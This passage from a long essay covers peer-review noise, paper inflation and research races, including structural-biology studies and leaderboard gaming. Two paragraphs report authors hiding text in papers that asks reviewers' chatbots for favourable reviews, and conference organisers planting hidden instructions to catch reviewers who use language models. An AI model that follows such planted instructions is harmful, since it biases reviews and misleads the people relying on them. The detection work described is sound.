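If two committees each accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would disagree on 37.5% of them, and three-quarters of the papers accepted by one committee would be rejected by the other. Real reviewers do better than that, but by less than most authors would hope. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, later followed up on the papers and found that reviewers' scores correlated with later citations among the rejected papers but not among the accepted ones. They concluded that the reviewers had been good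 at spotting poor papers but bad at spotting good ones.

An author with a decent paper therefore has a reason to keep trying. If each attempt has a 25% chance and the decisions are independent, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is

$$1 - 0.75^3 \approx 0.58$$

This is about right for someone who submits three different papers of the same quality, but too optimistic for one paper resubmitted after each rejection, because a rejection is some evidence that the paper is weak. If a committee accepts 25 of 100 papers and a second committee would change half of those choices, the second would accept 12 or 13 of the same papers and 12 or 13 of the 75 that the first rejected. A rejected paper then has about a 17% chance at the next conference. Over three attempts, a typical paper's chance of acceptance is between 38% and 48%, ignoring any improvements its authors make between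 submissions.

Suppose the student with the bird photographs can spend a year on either one careful paper with a 50% chance of acceptance at any conference or three rushed papers with a 20% chance each.

| | One careful paper | Three rushed papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average number accepted, one attempt per paper | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Average number accepted, up to three attempts per paper | 0.88 | 1.46 |

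A researcher can get more acceptances on average from three rushed papers than from one careful paper, even though each rushed paper is much less likely to get in. Resubmission widens the gap, because the careful paper can only be accepted once. If reviewers never made mistakes and all three rushed papers fell below their standard, none would get in. Reviewing errors therefore reward researchers for submitting more papers, at least when employers count papers instead of reading them.

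Resubmission also inflates submission counts. If 1,000 new papers each have a 25% chance of acceptance each time they are submitted, and their authors give up after three attempts, conferences will receive about 2,300 submissions. In 2026, authors withdrew 5,042 papers from ICLR before a decision, and many presumably went to another conference. ICLR's 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews that year, about four each. If reviewers with less time make more mistakes, authors have more reason to resubmit.

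An extra submission doesn't necessarily take a place from another paper. CVPR has kept its acceptance rate between about 20% and 25% for years, so it accepts more papers when more arrive, and in 2026 it accepted 4,089. Rivals lose out later, when they compete for jobs. If every applicant has four papers where they used to have two, the extra papers no longer help any of them, even though they all had to write more and reviewers had to read more.

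### Misconduct by authors and reviewers

In 2021 the computer scientist Michael Littman described collusion rings, in which researchers secretly tell each other which anonymous papers are theirs, volunteer to review them and give them high scores. He explained how the rings work but didn't show how common they are.

During the reviewing for ICLR 2026, somebody exploited a flaw in OpenReview, the website that handles the process, and published the names of many authors and reviewers. ICLR's organisers immediately began receiving reports of attempted collusion, threats and harassment. They reset all scores to what they were before the authors replied, and assigned every paper to a new area chair, the more senior researcher who weighs the reviews. Many cases came from people outside the ICLR community, so the episode is poor evidence about how researchers normally behave. But some came from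 inside it, and the organisers banned those people and rejected their papers.

Authors have also tried to influence reviewers' chatbots. They hide text in the paper that human readers won't see, asking for a favourable review, and hope the reviewer pastes the whole file into a language model. The Scientist mentions that some have been caught but doesn't say how many.

This only works on reviewers who let a chatbot write their reviews. Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University suspected that a chatbot had written a review of his ICLR 2026 submission, and offered a reward to anyone who would check the conference's other reviews. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 часа reports in *Скандал в света на ИИ* that Pangram Labs scanned 75,800 reviews and judged 21% to be entirely AI-written. Pangram sells software that detects AI-written text, so it benefits from a high number. ICLR's organisers, who ran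 two detectors of their own, say that the accuracy of such systems is "far from perfect". When both detectors classified a review as entirely machine-written, the organisers alerted the area chair and left the decision to them.

Invented references are easier to prove. Language models sometimes cite papers that don't exist, and ICLR's organisers searched submissions for these automatically. The search produced many false alarms, such as real papers whose foreign titles the authors had translated, so at least three people checked each suspect submission before the organisers rejected it. The organisers don't say how many submissions they rejected for invented references, but it can't be more than 779, the total they rejected without a full review for violations of every kind (4% of submissions). The search may well have missed authors who invented things that are harder to look up.

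In an earlier post, ICLR's organisers described possible cases of authors submitting several slightly different versions of the same paper, sometimes paraphrased by a language model. This gives an author several chances of acceptance at one conference for the work of writing one paper.

In *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (2026), Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon who was also scientific integrity chair of ICML 2026, lists 20 submissions to ICLR 2027 with unfinished or doubtful results. In about half of them, the text itself describes reported numbers as placeholders, simulated or hypothetical. One paper's table captions say that the best results are in bold and that the numbers "should be replaced by actual experimental runs before submission."

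Most of the others on the list contain blanks or "TBD" ("to be determined"), and one has them in its abstract in place of the main findings. Shah also lists more than ten arXiv papers. The abstract of one gives a 100% success rate at proving theorems, but the caption of the supporting table reads "Planning scenario, not measured results".

Shah searched for the statements automatically, checked the matches by hand and dropped the ambiguous ones. He says the statements don't establish whether anyone ran the experiments, whether AI was involved or whether anyone meant to mislead. Some authors may have run the experiments and forgotten to delete the note. A few of the entries are fairly innocent, such as a paper whose placeholders are zeros standing in for margins of error that other researchers never published.

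The list doesn't show how often this happens either. Twenty papers out of 60,000 would be one in 3,000, but a search like Shah's finds only papers that still contain the admission, and would miss an invented table whose caption had been deleted.

Shah has also tried talking to authors. In a September 2026 post on the blog of TMLR, a machine learning journal, he described how an editor-in-chief invited authors to discuss ten submissions. Most could not answer basic or technical questions about their work. TMLR was already about to reject all ten submissions without review, so the results cannot be generalized to its ordinary authors.

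### Making everyone slow down together

An author who submits fewer papers falls behind the others, so organisers have started to restrict everyone at once. For its 2027 conference, ICLR limited each author to 20 papers. Authors who have never published at a major conference may submit only one, unless they have a co-author who has.

ICLR's organisers explain the second rule with figures from 2026. About 20% of submissions had no author on the list of reviewers, so their authors added to the reviewing work without sharing it. The organisers rejected a quarter of these papers without review and accepted the rest at about half the usual rate. About 40% of these papers had an author who had submitted several of them. Many of the others were excellent, so the organisers did not shut newcomers out.

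Fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded the 20-paper limit in 2026, and none of them had more than 20 papers accepted. The organisers say they find it hard to imagine one person contributing meaningfully to 20 papers, and could have defended a much lower limit. They chose 20 because students in large groups often can't control which papers their professor joins, and might have lost their submissions under a tighter rule introduced at short notice.

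The organisers also concede that the rules do some harm. A biologist with a long record elsewhere may count as a newcomer, and so may a student with several good papers that careless reviewers rejected last time. Some people now need an experienced researcher's name on their paper, which creates a market in "gift authorship", credit for work that someone didn't do. The organisers say they are watching for this and ask people to report offers.

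If the 60,000 figure is roughly right, submissions tripled in the first year of the limits. The total might have risen even more without the limits, but it did not fall. Complaints about reviewing also continued. *ICLR 2027首轮评审，槽点有点多* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, describes the objections that followed the first reviews in early November.

arXiv has tightened its rules in stages. In late 2025 it stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science, and in January 2026 it began to require that an established author vouch for each new one, as Gault (2026) reports. In May it announced a one-year ban for anyone who submits AI-generated text without checking it. Moderators flag the paper, the head of the section has to confirm the evidence, and the author can appeal, according to ETV Bharat (2026). CERN Courier (2026) gives examples of sufficient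 evidence, including references to papers that don't exist and a leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers from an experiment. Several of the arXiv papers on Shah's list contain something very like that.

Since October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions a month. Rejected papers count towards the limit, because moderators had to read them too. But each paper counts only against the person who uploads it, and telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, expects large collaborations to take turns uploading. Five colleagues taking turns could post 120 papers a year. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv works out what good practice now is.

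The organisers of ICML 2026 tried to detect reviewers' misuse of language models. Everyone who submits a paper wants a careful review, but can save time by having a chatbot do their own reviewing. The organisers set two policies. One banned language models, and the other let reviewers use them for help but not for judging the paper or writing the review. Reviewers could choose a policy or say they had no preference. The organisers then hid instructions in the papers telling any language model to use certain phrases, and checked the reviews for those phrases.

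They found about 800 reviews that seemed to break the ban, checked each by hand, and rejected just under 500 papers by the reviewers responsible. In the two-lab example, this raises *c*, the penalty for rushing, because a careless reviewer now risks having their own paper rejected. Shah, who led the effort, told The Scientist that he had hardly ever seen such strong support for anything in peer review.

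It is less clear that the ban improved the reviews. In the study Voss cites, average scores under the two policies differed by only 0.002 points. Either many reviewers ignored the ban without getting caught, or a chatbot's help made little difference to the scores. A reviewer can give the same score with better or worse reasons, so the comparison doesn't show which policy served authors better.

NeurIPS set the same trap in 2026 by hiding instructions in papers under review. Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, found one in a paper he was reviewing, assumed the authors were trying to cheat, and recommended rejection. He changed his mind when he found another in the second paper he was reviewing. The organisers have been telling reviewers who notice the instructions not to hold them against authors, but a reviewer who doesn't ask about them might still do so.

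Organisers can also make careful work less time-consuming. *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that gives authors private feedback from a language model before the deadline. When ICML tried the same tool, 31% of the responding authors with experimental results said that it had prompted them to run new experiments. This figure is self-reported, and people who liked the tool may have been more likely to answer. Still, if the tool finds a missing baseline in an hour, an author loses less time by being careful, whatever her rivals do.

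### Recht's objection

Recht, who defends open competition on benchmarks, thinks the people running conferences are making things worse. He calls the process "already meaningless" and argues that conferences approve a more or less random quarter of submissions as fit for a CV. Every new rule, he says, gives authors and reviewers another chore, which they hand to a language model. He expects that next time reviewers will check a paper for hidden instructions before uploading it to one. Program committees used to be small groups that met and discussed every paper, and he thinks they have become bureaucracies that police thousands of strangers.

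Recht has a point about the adaptation. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier that detection tools are useful only for a short time because the AI tools change and users react to whatever arXiv does. Recht also mocks the evidence behind ICML's two policies. The organisers sent their final survey to 500 reviewers, and 74 answered.

But reviewing is better than random. In the 2021 experiment, about half of the accepted papers would have been accepted again, compared with a quarter under a lottery. Even a bad filter can matter a great deal to someone without a famous supervisor. A young researcher who started out in India replied under Recht's post that people there still treat acceptance at NeurIPS or ICML as the highest bar. The researcher said that hearing it called meaningless felt like having the door slammed in their face. If employers stopped trusting conferences,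 they might judge applicants by their university instead.

Recht hopes that something better will arise spontaneously but doesn't say what. Hiemstra suggests that conferences invite their speakers. This would end the flood of submissions but give a lot of power to whoever chooses the speakers.

Another possibility is to change what employers and universities count. 侯 (2026), in *一份“慢科研”倡议和一群慢不下来的本科生*, reports on an appeal for "slow research" in China that asked professors not to judge graduate applicants by their number of papers. Han Xiaoguang, an associate professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, had not expected opinion to turn against the appeal so sharply within a month. Even students who hate the competition could reasonably oppose the appeal, because those who have already written several papers would like them to count, and applicants can't tell which professors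 will keep their word.

### More researchers, cheaper papers or fiercer competition?

Part of the growth comes from more people doing machine learning. ICLR's organisers say that much of it came before AI tools could play a serious part in research. From 2016 to 2024, arXiv's September submissions rose by about 10% a year, which growth in the number of scientists could easily explain. Since then they have risen by about 40% a year. Boboris also reports a sharp increase in submissions per author, which growth in the number of authors can't explain.

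Easy text generation fits the timing much better. ICLR's organisers write that people can now produce "paper-shaped objects" in areas they know nothing about, without being able to check the claims. arXiv's moderators are seeing more thin papers and more studies split into several papers.

But chatbots did not sharply increase submissions in every field at once. In early 2026 the mathematician Peter Woit thought that submissions in theoretical high-energy physics had nearly doubled. A reader pointed out that he might have counted papers by the date of their latest revision. Woit corrected the figures in *Looks Like it is Happening…* (2026), which showed that January's submissions had risen by 13%, from 544 to 617. Physicists could use the same chatbots as everyone else, but perhaps they had less to gain from extra papers. Or perhaps they were slower to start, since Woit's figures stop in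 February and arXiv's record came in September.

Chatbots make papers easier to write, and competition for jobs gives researchers a reason to write more of them. Industry pay makes some of those jobs very attractive. ICLR's organisers say that as academic and industry jobs become more competitive, even established researchers feel pressure to produce more papers with these tools. The organisers are well placed to know, but they offer this as an impression and give no figures. The tools and the competition also work together. If employers ignored paper counts, easier writing would probably produce fewer extra papers, and without the tools, equally desperate applicants would not have time to write as many.

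The surge is weaker evidence of racing among ordinary academics than it appears from the totals. Gault quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying in a statement that "a relatively small proportion of authors" submit a large number of the low-quality papers. Some of them may have no academic rivals and just want their name on something. Careless papers can also multiply without a race, as they did in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, where no lab observed another. A much clearer case would be a researcher who would rather write one good paper a year but writes four because the other applicants have four. The organisers' remarks and the Chinese appeal suggest that such people exist, but neither includes a count.

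## Does status competition cause the corner-cutting, and does it need profit?

Some of the best evidence on whether competition for credit makes scientists less careful comes from structural biology, where researchers work out the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. They sometimes race to publish the same shape, and a public database scores the quality of every result. Machine learning has no equivalent, because a benchmark score measures how well a program works, not how carefully its inventor tested it.

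A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, and drug designers often need to know that shape. Most structural biologists grow crystals of the protein, fire X-rays at them, and work backwards from the pattern of scattered rays to the positions of the atoms. Growing a good crystal takes a lot of trial and error. Fitting the atoms to the X-ray data can take from hours to weeks, and the scientist decides when the fit is good enough. She can save time by settling for a mediocre crystal or stopping early.

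### When to stop and publish

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, start from a model in which two scientists may be working on the same protein, and neither can see what the other is doing. Each decides how much to invest in getting the project started. If it starts, she chooses how long to work on it, *m*. The quality of her result, *Q*(*m*), rises towards a maximum of 1, but more and more slowly. The result is worth *P* × *Q*(*m*), where *P* is the project's potential, meaning the credit that perfect work would earn. Whoever publishes first receives a share *F* of that value and the other receives a smaller share *S*, so her expected credit is

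$$e^{-rm}\,P\,Q(m)\,\big[\pi F + (1-\pi)S\big]$$

Here π is her chance of coming first, and *r* is the rate at which she discounts credit that arrives later.

Another month of work raises the quality but lowers π. How much it lowers π depends on *g*, the probability that she has a rival at all, and on how close together the two probably started. Hill and Stein assume she thinks the rival is equally likely to have started at any time within Δ years of her own start. Each extra year of work then lowers her chance of coming first by *g*/2Δ. If both scientists reason this way and work for the same length of time, they stop when

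$$\frac{Q'(m)}{Q(m)} = r + \frac{g}{2\Delta}\cdot\frac{F-S}{F-\tfrac{g}{2}(F-S)}$$

The left side is how fast further work improves the result, relative to its current quality. The right side is how fast waiting reduces her expected credit, partly through delay and partly because the rival might finish first.

The potential *P* has dropped out, so a project's importance doesn't by itself make anyone rush. But scientists invest more in starting important projects, which makes a rival more likely, and scientists stop sooner when a rival is more likely. Hill and Stein therefore predict that scientists will do their worst work on the questions they consider most important.

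Suppose a scientist's project reaches 63% of its maximum quality after one year, 86% after two and 95% after three. Suppose also that credit loses about 5% of its value for each year of delay, and that any rival started within a year of her. How long she works on the project then depends heavily on how much credit she would get for finishing second.

| | Time spent | Quality reached |
|---|---|---|
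| No rival | 3.0 years | 95% |
| A certain rival, and second place earns 79% of first | 1.9 years | 86% |
| A certain rival, and second place earns 41% of first | 1.1 years | 68% |
| A certain rival, and second place earns nothing | 0.7 years | 49% |

The rates of improvement are invented. The 79% and the 41% are real estimates, and the gap between them turns out to matter.

### What happened to the most important proteins

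To test the prediction, Hill and Stein used the Protein Data Bank, where most journals require scientists to deposit a structure before publishing it. They studied 20,434 structures of proteins that nobody had deposited before, and combined three of the database's quality scores into one index. The first measures how much detail the X-ray data contain. The second, called R-free, measures how well the fitted model matches about a tenth of the data, which the scientist set aside before fitting, as the bird student did with her test photographs. The third counts implausible bends in the chain, which are usually mistakes. The database calculates or checks all three scores itself, so scientists can't exaggerate them.

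They estimated each protein's potential by predicting how often other papers would cite its structure in the first three years, using facts a scientist would know in advance, such as which organism the protein comes from and how many papers already discuss it. The prediction is rough and explains about 18% of the variation in citation rank. They measured time spent as the gap between the X-ray session and the deposit, which leaves out the months of growing crystals. They counted a race when two teams had each deposited nearly the same protein before either result became public.

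Hill and Stein compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with proteins at the 10th. About 10% of the high-potential proteins were in a race, compared with 6% of the low-potential ones. Scientists finished the high-potential structures two and a half months sooner, on projects that took nearly two years, and the quality of those structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower. If the quality scores follow a bell curve, a typical high-potential structure is worse than about three-quarters of the low-potential ones.

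When Hill and Stein adjusted for the size of the molecule, which strongly predicts quality, the difference in quality shrank by only a tenth, so it probably does not arise mainly because important proteins are harder to solve. It also does not seem to be only that careless scientists choose important proteins. Among structures from the same senior scientist, the high-potential ones were still about half a standard deviation worse, although the difference in time was no longer statistically significant.

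### Scientists with less reason to come first

About a fifth of the structures came from "structural genomics" groups, which are publicly funded to solve a wide variety of proteins so that later ones become easier. These groups published papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other laboratories. If important proteins are harder to solve for reasons other than size, the quality of these groups' work should fall as potential rises, just as steeply as it does for other laboratories.

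For proteins of low potential, ordinary laboratories and structural genomics groups produced work of about equal quality. Between low and high potential, quality fell by 0.4 standard deviations more in the ordinary laboratories than in the structural genomics groups. Ordinary laboratories also spent less time on important proteins, while the structural genomics groups spent slightly more.

The structural genomics groups were still more than a year faster per structure overall, because they often deposited a structure without writing a paper. Even in this field, then, finishing quickly doesn't necessarily mean rushing.

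The quality of the groups' own work also fell as a protein's potential rose, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. If this is because the groups care a little about coming first, the full effect of competition is closer to 0.7 standard deviations. It may instead be because important proteins are somewhat harder to solve, in which case the effect is closer to 0.4. Hill and Stein prefer the lower figure, which they regard as conservative.

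This comparison separates people who compete for credit from people who don't better than anything in machine learning does. But the groups may differ in other ways. One of them, the Structural Genomics Consortium, describes itself as "less influenced by personal, institutional or commercial gain". Its scientists may therefore care less about both money and priority, and the comparison doesn't show which of these made them more careful.

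### Results that don't fit so well

A more direct test gives a weaker result. Hill and Stein compared proteins that teams were actually racing to study with proteins that weren't the subject of a race. The racing teams finished five months sooner, but their structures were only 0.02 standard deviations worse, a difference well within the margin of error.

Hill and Stein had expected this test to understate the effect, because scientists act on their fear of a rival and usually can't tell whether one exists. They therefore looked for a trait that makes a rival more likely without making a protein harder to work on, and chose whether the protein is human, since human proteins have more medical uses. Human proteins were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race. Work on them took about two months less and was 0.2 standard deviations lower in quality, although human proteins are, if anything,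 slightly simpler than others.

This can't be the whole explanation. If actual races are just a noisy measure of fear, the noise should shrink the effects on time and on quality by the same factor. When scaled to a race that is certain to happen, the effect on time is about 12 times larger when estimated from human proteins than from actual races. The effect on quality is 7.1 standard deviations when estimated from human proteins, so the estimate from actual races should be about a twelfth of that, or 0.6. It is 0.02. Perhaps only unusually good teams get far enough to be in a late race, and their skill hides the damage. Or perhaps human proteins score worse for some reason other than competition, in which case the effect of competition is smaller than the human-protein estimate suggests.

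Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment, which avoids the problem of some proteins being harder than others. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. They randomly told some that another team was almost certainly working on the same thing, and told the rest that almost certainly nobody was. Those with a rival expected to finish in 11 months instead of 17. They also planned fewer checks, but the drop was only 3.4% on an index of six checks, which included replicating the key experiments and proofreading the manuscript. The drop was between 5% and 10% for the more substantial checks.

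Oddly, people would save a third of the time while giving up few of the checks. They may plan to work longer hours or drop other projects, which would be unpleasant for them but wouldn't harm the result. They may also not want to admit, even anonymously, that they would skip a replication.

Hill and Stein then sent the survey to researchers in other fields, including ecology, optics and social psychology, and 8,237 people answered in all. Ten of the eleven groups planned fewer checks when they had a rival, and in nine the difference was statistically significant. Machine learning wasn't among the fields, and fewer than one in ten of the people they contacted replied.

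Competition for credit does seem to lower quality in at least some sciences, but the effect is moderate, and later work repairs much of it. Hill and Stein compared the first structure of each protein with the best one deposited later and found that about three-quarters of the lost quality eventually came back. The first improvement took three years on average, and they estimate that scientists have spent between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion on solving proteins again. The top of this range wrongly assumes that every repeated structure was an attempt to repair a rushed one.

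Most of the expense comes from growing the crystals, because a scientist who wants a sharper structure usually has to start again with new ones. Rerunning a machine learning program usually costs far less, but retuning every rival method for a fair comparison is closer in cost to growing new crystals.

### What it costs to come second

In the two-lab example, a lab gains by rushing if half the gap between first and second place is more than what it loses by rushing. The 10 and the 4 were invented, but real numbers are available from structural biology. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which the losing team had already deposited its structure when the winner's came out. The losers had finished the work and would presumably have been credited as first if the other team had been slower.

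The losing papers received 21% fewer citations than the winning ones, and were 20% less likely to appear in one of the ten leading journals. If first place is worth 1, second place is therefore worth 0.79 in citations, and rushing pays if

$$c < \frac{1 - 0.79}{2} = 0.105$$

A lab is better off taking its time if the embarrassment or lost sleep from rushing would outweigh 10.5% of the credit for first place.

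But scientists don't know these figures when they decide how long to work. Hill and Stein surveyed 915 structural biologists, who expected to fare much worse than the figures suggest.

| | In the database | What scientists expected |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first, after a team submits its paper | 3% | 25% |
| Chance of still publishing after losing | 85% | 66% |
| Citations lost by coming second | 21% | 59% |
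| Rushing pays if it costs less than | 10.5% of first place | 29.5% of first place |

The last row applies the two-lab condition to the citations. With the expected loss of 59%, the limit is almost the same as the 30% in the invented example.

These limits assume that a rival certainly exists. If the chance of one is *g*, the gain from rushing is multiplied by *g*. About 8% of new structures from ordinary laboratories were in a late race, which would cut the limit from 10.5% to 0.8%. But survey participants who imagined an important project thought there was a 72% chance of a rival, which together with the expected loss gives a limit of 21%. The 8% leaves out rivals who were further behind or had given up, so the true figure is higher, but scientists probably still rush more than the real stakes justify. If so, telling them how races usually end might make them more careful without the need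 for an agreement.

The fear is more reasonable for some people. Scientists who lost a race also received 17% fewer citations to their later work, and novices who lost received 32% fewer. Unknown labs lose proportionally more than well-known ones. When a well-known lab beat an unknown one, it received 66% of the two papers' citations, leaving the unknown lab with 34%. When an unknown lab beat a well-known one, it received only 47%, leaving the well-known lab with 53%. Losing instead of winning therefore lowers either lab's share by 13 points, which is 28% of the unknown lab's winning share and 20% of the well-known lab's.

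Citations may also be a poor guide to the stakes in machine learning. Two teams that solve the same protein structure get nearly the same answer, and the second paper still has some value as confirmation. A method that comes second on a leaderboard may be just as original as the winner, but a reviewer can reject it for failing to beat the state of the art. The gap between first and second could therefore be wider than 21%, though nobody seems to have measured it the same way.

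### Competition where there was little to sell

An American researcher can't patent the structure of a natural protein, and patents on protein structures were rare even before the Supreme Court ruled out patents on natural products in 2013. A university biologist who publishes a structure first so has little to sell. Hill and Stein contrast this with patent races, in which inventors compete for profits. Of the scientists in their data, 15% worked at non-profit laboratories or private companies, and most of the rest worked at universities and research centres.

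Money may still have mattered. Hill and Stein point out that a scientist with a reputation gets grants and promotions. Drug companies also care about many of the proteins with the highest potential, and a biologist who solves the structure of one may hope for a consultancy or a job. The protein evidence therefore counts against the claim that people race only when an owner stands to profit, but it doesn't rule out that they race for their own salaries.

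Charles Darwin complained about similar behaviour among naturalists in the nineteenth century. By custom, whoever first described a species had their name attached to it, and Darwin thought this put "a premium on hasty and careless work". Hill and Stein quote him to show that the worry is old. His remark is only a complaint, but it describes a race for credit among people who had very little money to gain and no biotechnology jobs to compete for.

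The early crystallographers managed to avoid racing for a while. A scientist who had grown crystals of a protein could announce it, and other laboratories would usually leave her to solve it. Hill and Stein note that this is close to what their model recommends. Having several teams helps while nobody knows whether the protein will crystallise, but once one team has succeeded, a rival only makes it hurry. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved structures became scarce. This fits the coordination-failure view well, since repeated contact and a small community made the agreement possible and growth undid it. (The growth may itself have owed something to the drug industry.)

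In machine learning, too, inflated and trivial results appeared without a commercial boom. Bledsoe and Browning published their inflated accuracy in the era of punch cards, and Saitta complained about dull papers in 1995, long before companies were hiring most of the field's new PhDs. These examples are weaker evidence of racing, since Bledsoe and Browning had no leaderboard.

Inventors seem to consider company papers more reliable than academic ones, the opposite of what we would expect if profit were the main cause of careless work. *How bad is publish-or-perish for the quality of science?*, from What's New Under the Sun, reports that Michaël Bikard found 39 discoveries that university and company scientists had made independently at about the same time. Patents were 23% less likely to cite the university paper than the company paper on the same discovery.

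Bikard also interviewed 48 scientists and inventors. A senior scientist at a biotechnology firm told him that academics only have to get a paper into a good journal, while a company has to get a drug approved, and any mistake along the way will make the drug fail. On this account, a company is careful because it wants a profit. But the citations measure trust, not quality, and What's New Under the Sun acknowledges that inventors could prefer company papers for many reasons, such as knowing the people who wrote them.

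The argument also depends on how soon a mistake costs the company money. A drug company that wrongly believes its drug works will probably find out in a clinical trial, but a company that advertises a misleading benchmark score may have made its sales by the time anyone notices.

### Computer scientists who don't need the top score

Comparing subfields of computer science could show where the pressure to report top scores comes from, since researchers in the same department have similar salaries but face different reviewers. For *The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026), Pouya Sadeghi interviewed eight researchers about leaderboards for large language models. Five were doctoral students, two were postdoctoral researchers and one was a master's student.

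Of the eight researchers interviewed, all three who worked on natural language processing said that reviewers expected them to compare their methods with the state of the art. One called this "a tradition". None of the other five reported such pressure. Researchers in human-computer interaction said that their reviewers accept papers that use older models, and those in systems and privacy said that their fields judge work by its theoretical guarantees. Five of the eight had hardly heard of the leaderboards before the interview.

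If the three participants who reported pressure had been picked at random from the eight, the chance that they would be exactly the three language researchers would be 1 in 56. But the sample wasn't random, because recruitment relied on one university department and on participants suggesting others. Some of the eight may therefore have known each other and shared opinions. Sadeghi and colleagues say the sample is too small to support general claims.

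Even if the pattern is real, eight interviews aren't enough to tell whether status or capitalism explains it. Someone who blames status can say that language researchers compete for top scores because their reviewers admire high scores, while privacy researchers compete just as hard for elegant proofs. Privacy researchers can also get well-paid industry jobs, so the prospect of money doesn't on its own make people chase leaderboards. Someone who blames capitalism can answer that language models are the products companies most want to sell now, so a high score in that subfield is worth more money than a proof about privacy.

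The language researchers also described pressure to compare their methods with others, which isn't the same as cutting corners. It is sensible for reviewers to ask for a comparison with the best existing method, but requiring the new method to win causes problems. One participant complained that reviewers sometimes asked why a paper hadn't used a larger model when the university couldn't afford to run one. Another responded to competition by avoiding crowded benchmarks and looking for tasks on which the top models did badly, much as some of Strevens's scientists leave the crowded approach.

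### How to separate status from money

The cash bonuses that some Chinese universities have paid staff for papers would make a useful test. A bonus adds to a professor's income, but the university has no owners to share in the gain. If papers became more careless wherever bonuses were introduced, and more careful again when they ended, personal income would be a cause of corner-cutting even without anyone's profit. That would count against the view that status alone is enough, but it wouldn't support blaming shareholders, since a government ministry could cause the same harm by paying for papers.

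The result would be hard to interpret if universities introduced bonuses at the same time as they began counting papers for promotion. A bonus also makes public what the university admires, so it can raise a paper's status as well as the payment for it.

In structural biology, the gap in credit between first and second place is 21%. Suppose status accounts for 40% of that gap and expected money for the rest. Taking the money away would then lower the limit from 10.5% to 4.2% of the credit for first place. Labs that lose almost nothing by rushing would carry on, and labs that lose 8% would stop. Whether racing requires profit or pay may therefore vary from one lab to the next.

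A sudden change in industry hiring would help separate the effects of status and money. If companies stopped recruiting computer vision researchers but kept recruiting language researchers, vision researchers would expect to earn less, while their conferences, prizes and leaderboards stayed the same. Someone could then rerun the baselines from a few hundred papers in each subfield, written before and after the change, and see whether vision researchers had become more careful. The comparison would work only if the two subfields had been following similar trends beforehand, and the hiring freeze might make the remaining jobs so scarce that people competed harder for them.

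Organisers could run a cleaner test by inviting 200 teams to a new machine learning contest and recording every training run. They would name half the teams, chosen at random, on a public leaderboard and give the others their scores in private. Within each half, they would offer a cash prize to some teams, also chosen at random. They would then count the teams that failed to tune the baseline or repeat their runs. If 60% of the ranked teams and 40% of the unranked teams did so, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing whether public ranking has less effect without a cash prize would take roughly four times as many teams for an effect of the same size.

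The people running the contests would also have to keep recruiters from rewarding rank with money. They could show the leaderboard only to entrants and adopt TREC's rule against advertising results. To tell racing from ordinary carelessness, they could run some of the contests with a single entrant, who would know there were no competitors and would get the same reward for reaching a fixed score.

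## How far a race for papers resembles a race to build powerful AI

Nobody has run such an experiment inside an AI company, where people may compete for money, rank and national power at once. Public leaderboards are the closest comparison, because companies and university researchers want the same top scores on them.

### Companies on the leaderboards

In 2015 the best image recognition programs made mistakes on about 5% of ImageNet's photographs. The Chinese search company Baidu claimed an error rate of 4.58%, compared with 4.8% for Google and 4.94% for Microsoft (The Register, 2015). To stop teams tuning their programs to the secret test photographs, the organisers allowed only two submissions a week. They later announced on ImageNet's website (2015) that a Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times in under six months, about four times as often as the rules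 allowed.

The organisers explained that a team could use the extra submissions to pick whichever of many similar programs happened to score highest, and to decide what to try next. The first advantage was probably small. Each score came from 100,000 photographs, so the best of 200 equally good programs would beat their average by about 0.18 points if their mistakes were independent, and by less if they failed on the same photographs. Baidu's lead over Google was 0.22 points. The second advantage is harder to estimate.

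The organisers asked Baidu to stay away for a year. Ren Wu, who led the team, apologised for exceeding the submission limit. Baidu dismissed him after an inquiry, and he then said the team had broken no rules and the accusation of cheating was baseless, according to AIwire (2015). A company may want a top score to attract customers, while a team leader may want it for his own reputation. The dismissal suggests that these motives can conflict, but nobody has shown which one led to the extra submissions.

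Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that began at the University of California, Berkeley, had no such limit. Visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed language models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores. A model that leads another by 17 points should win about 52% of their contests. Willison (2025) says in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that billions of dollars of investment now depend partly on these scores.

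Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena in the month before it released Llama 4. A company that does this can choose to publish only its best result. To see how much this could help, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine in between.

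The site's operators, LMArena, dispute much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They say that they published their testing policy in March 2024, that anyone may test privately if there is capacity, and that the difference between the identical models' two scores is within the margin of error. They calculate that a company that tests 50 versions gains about 11 points, which it loses as new votes come in. They promised to mark some scores as provisional until this has happened.

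The margin of error doesn't settle the matter, because a company exploits luck when it picks the best of many scores. But the operators' answer about new votes is good, and Singh and colleagues are unclear about the size of the effect. They give a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. The operators object that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. Both sides also have a stake in the dispute, since many of the critics work for Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard, and the operators are defending their own site.

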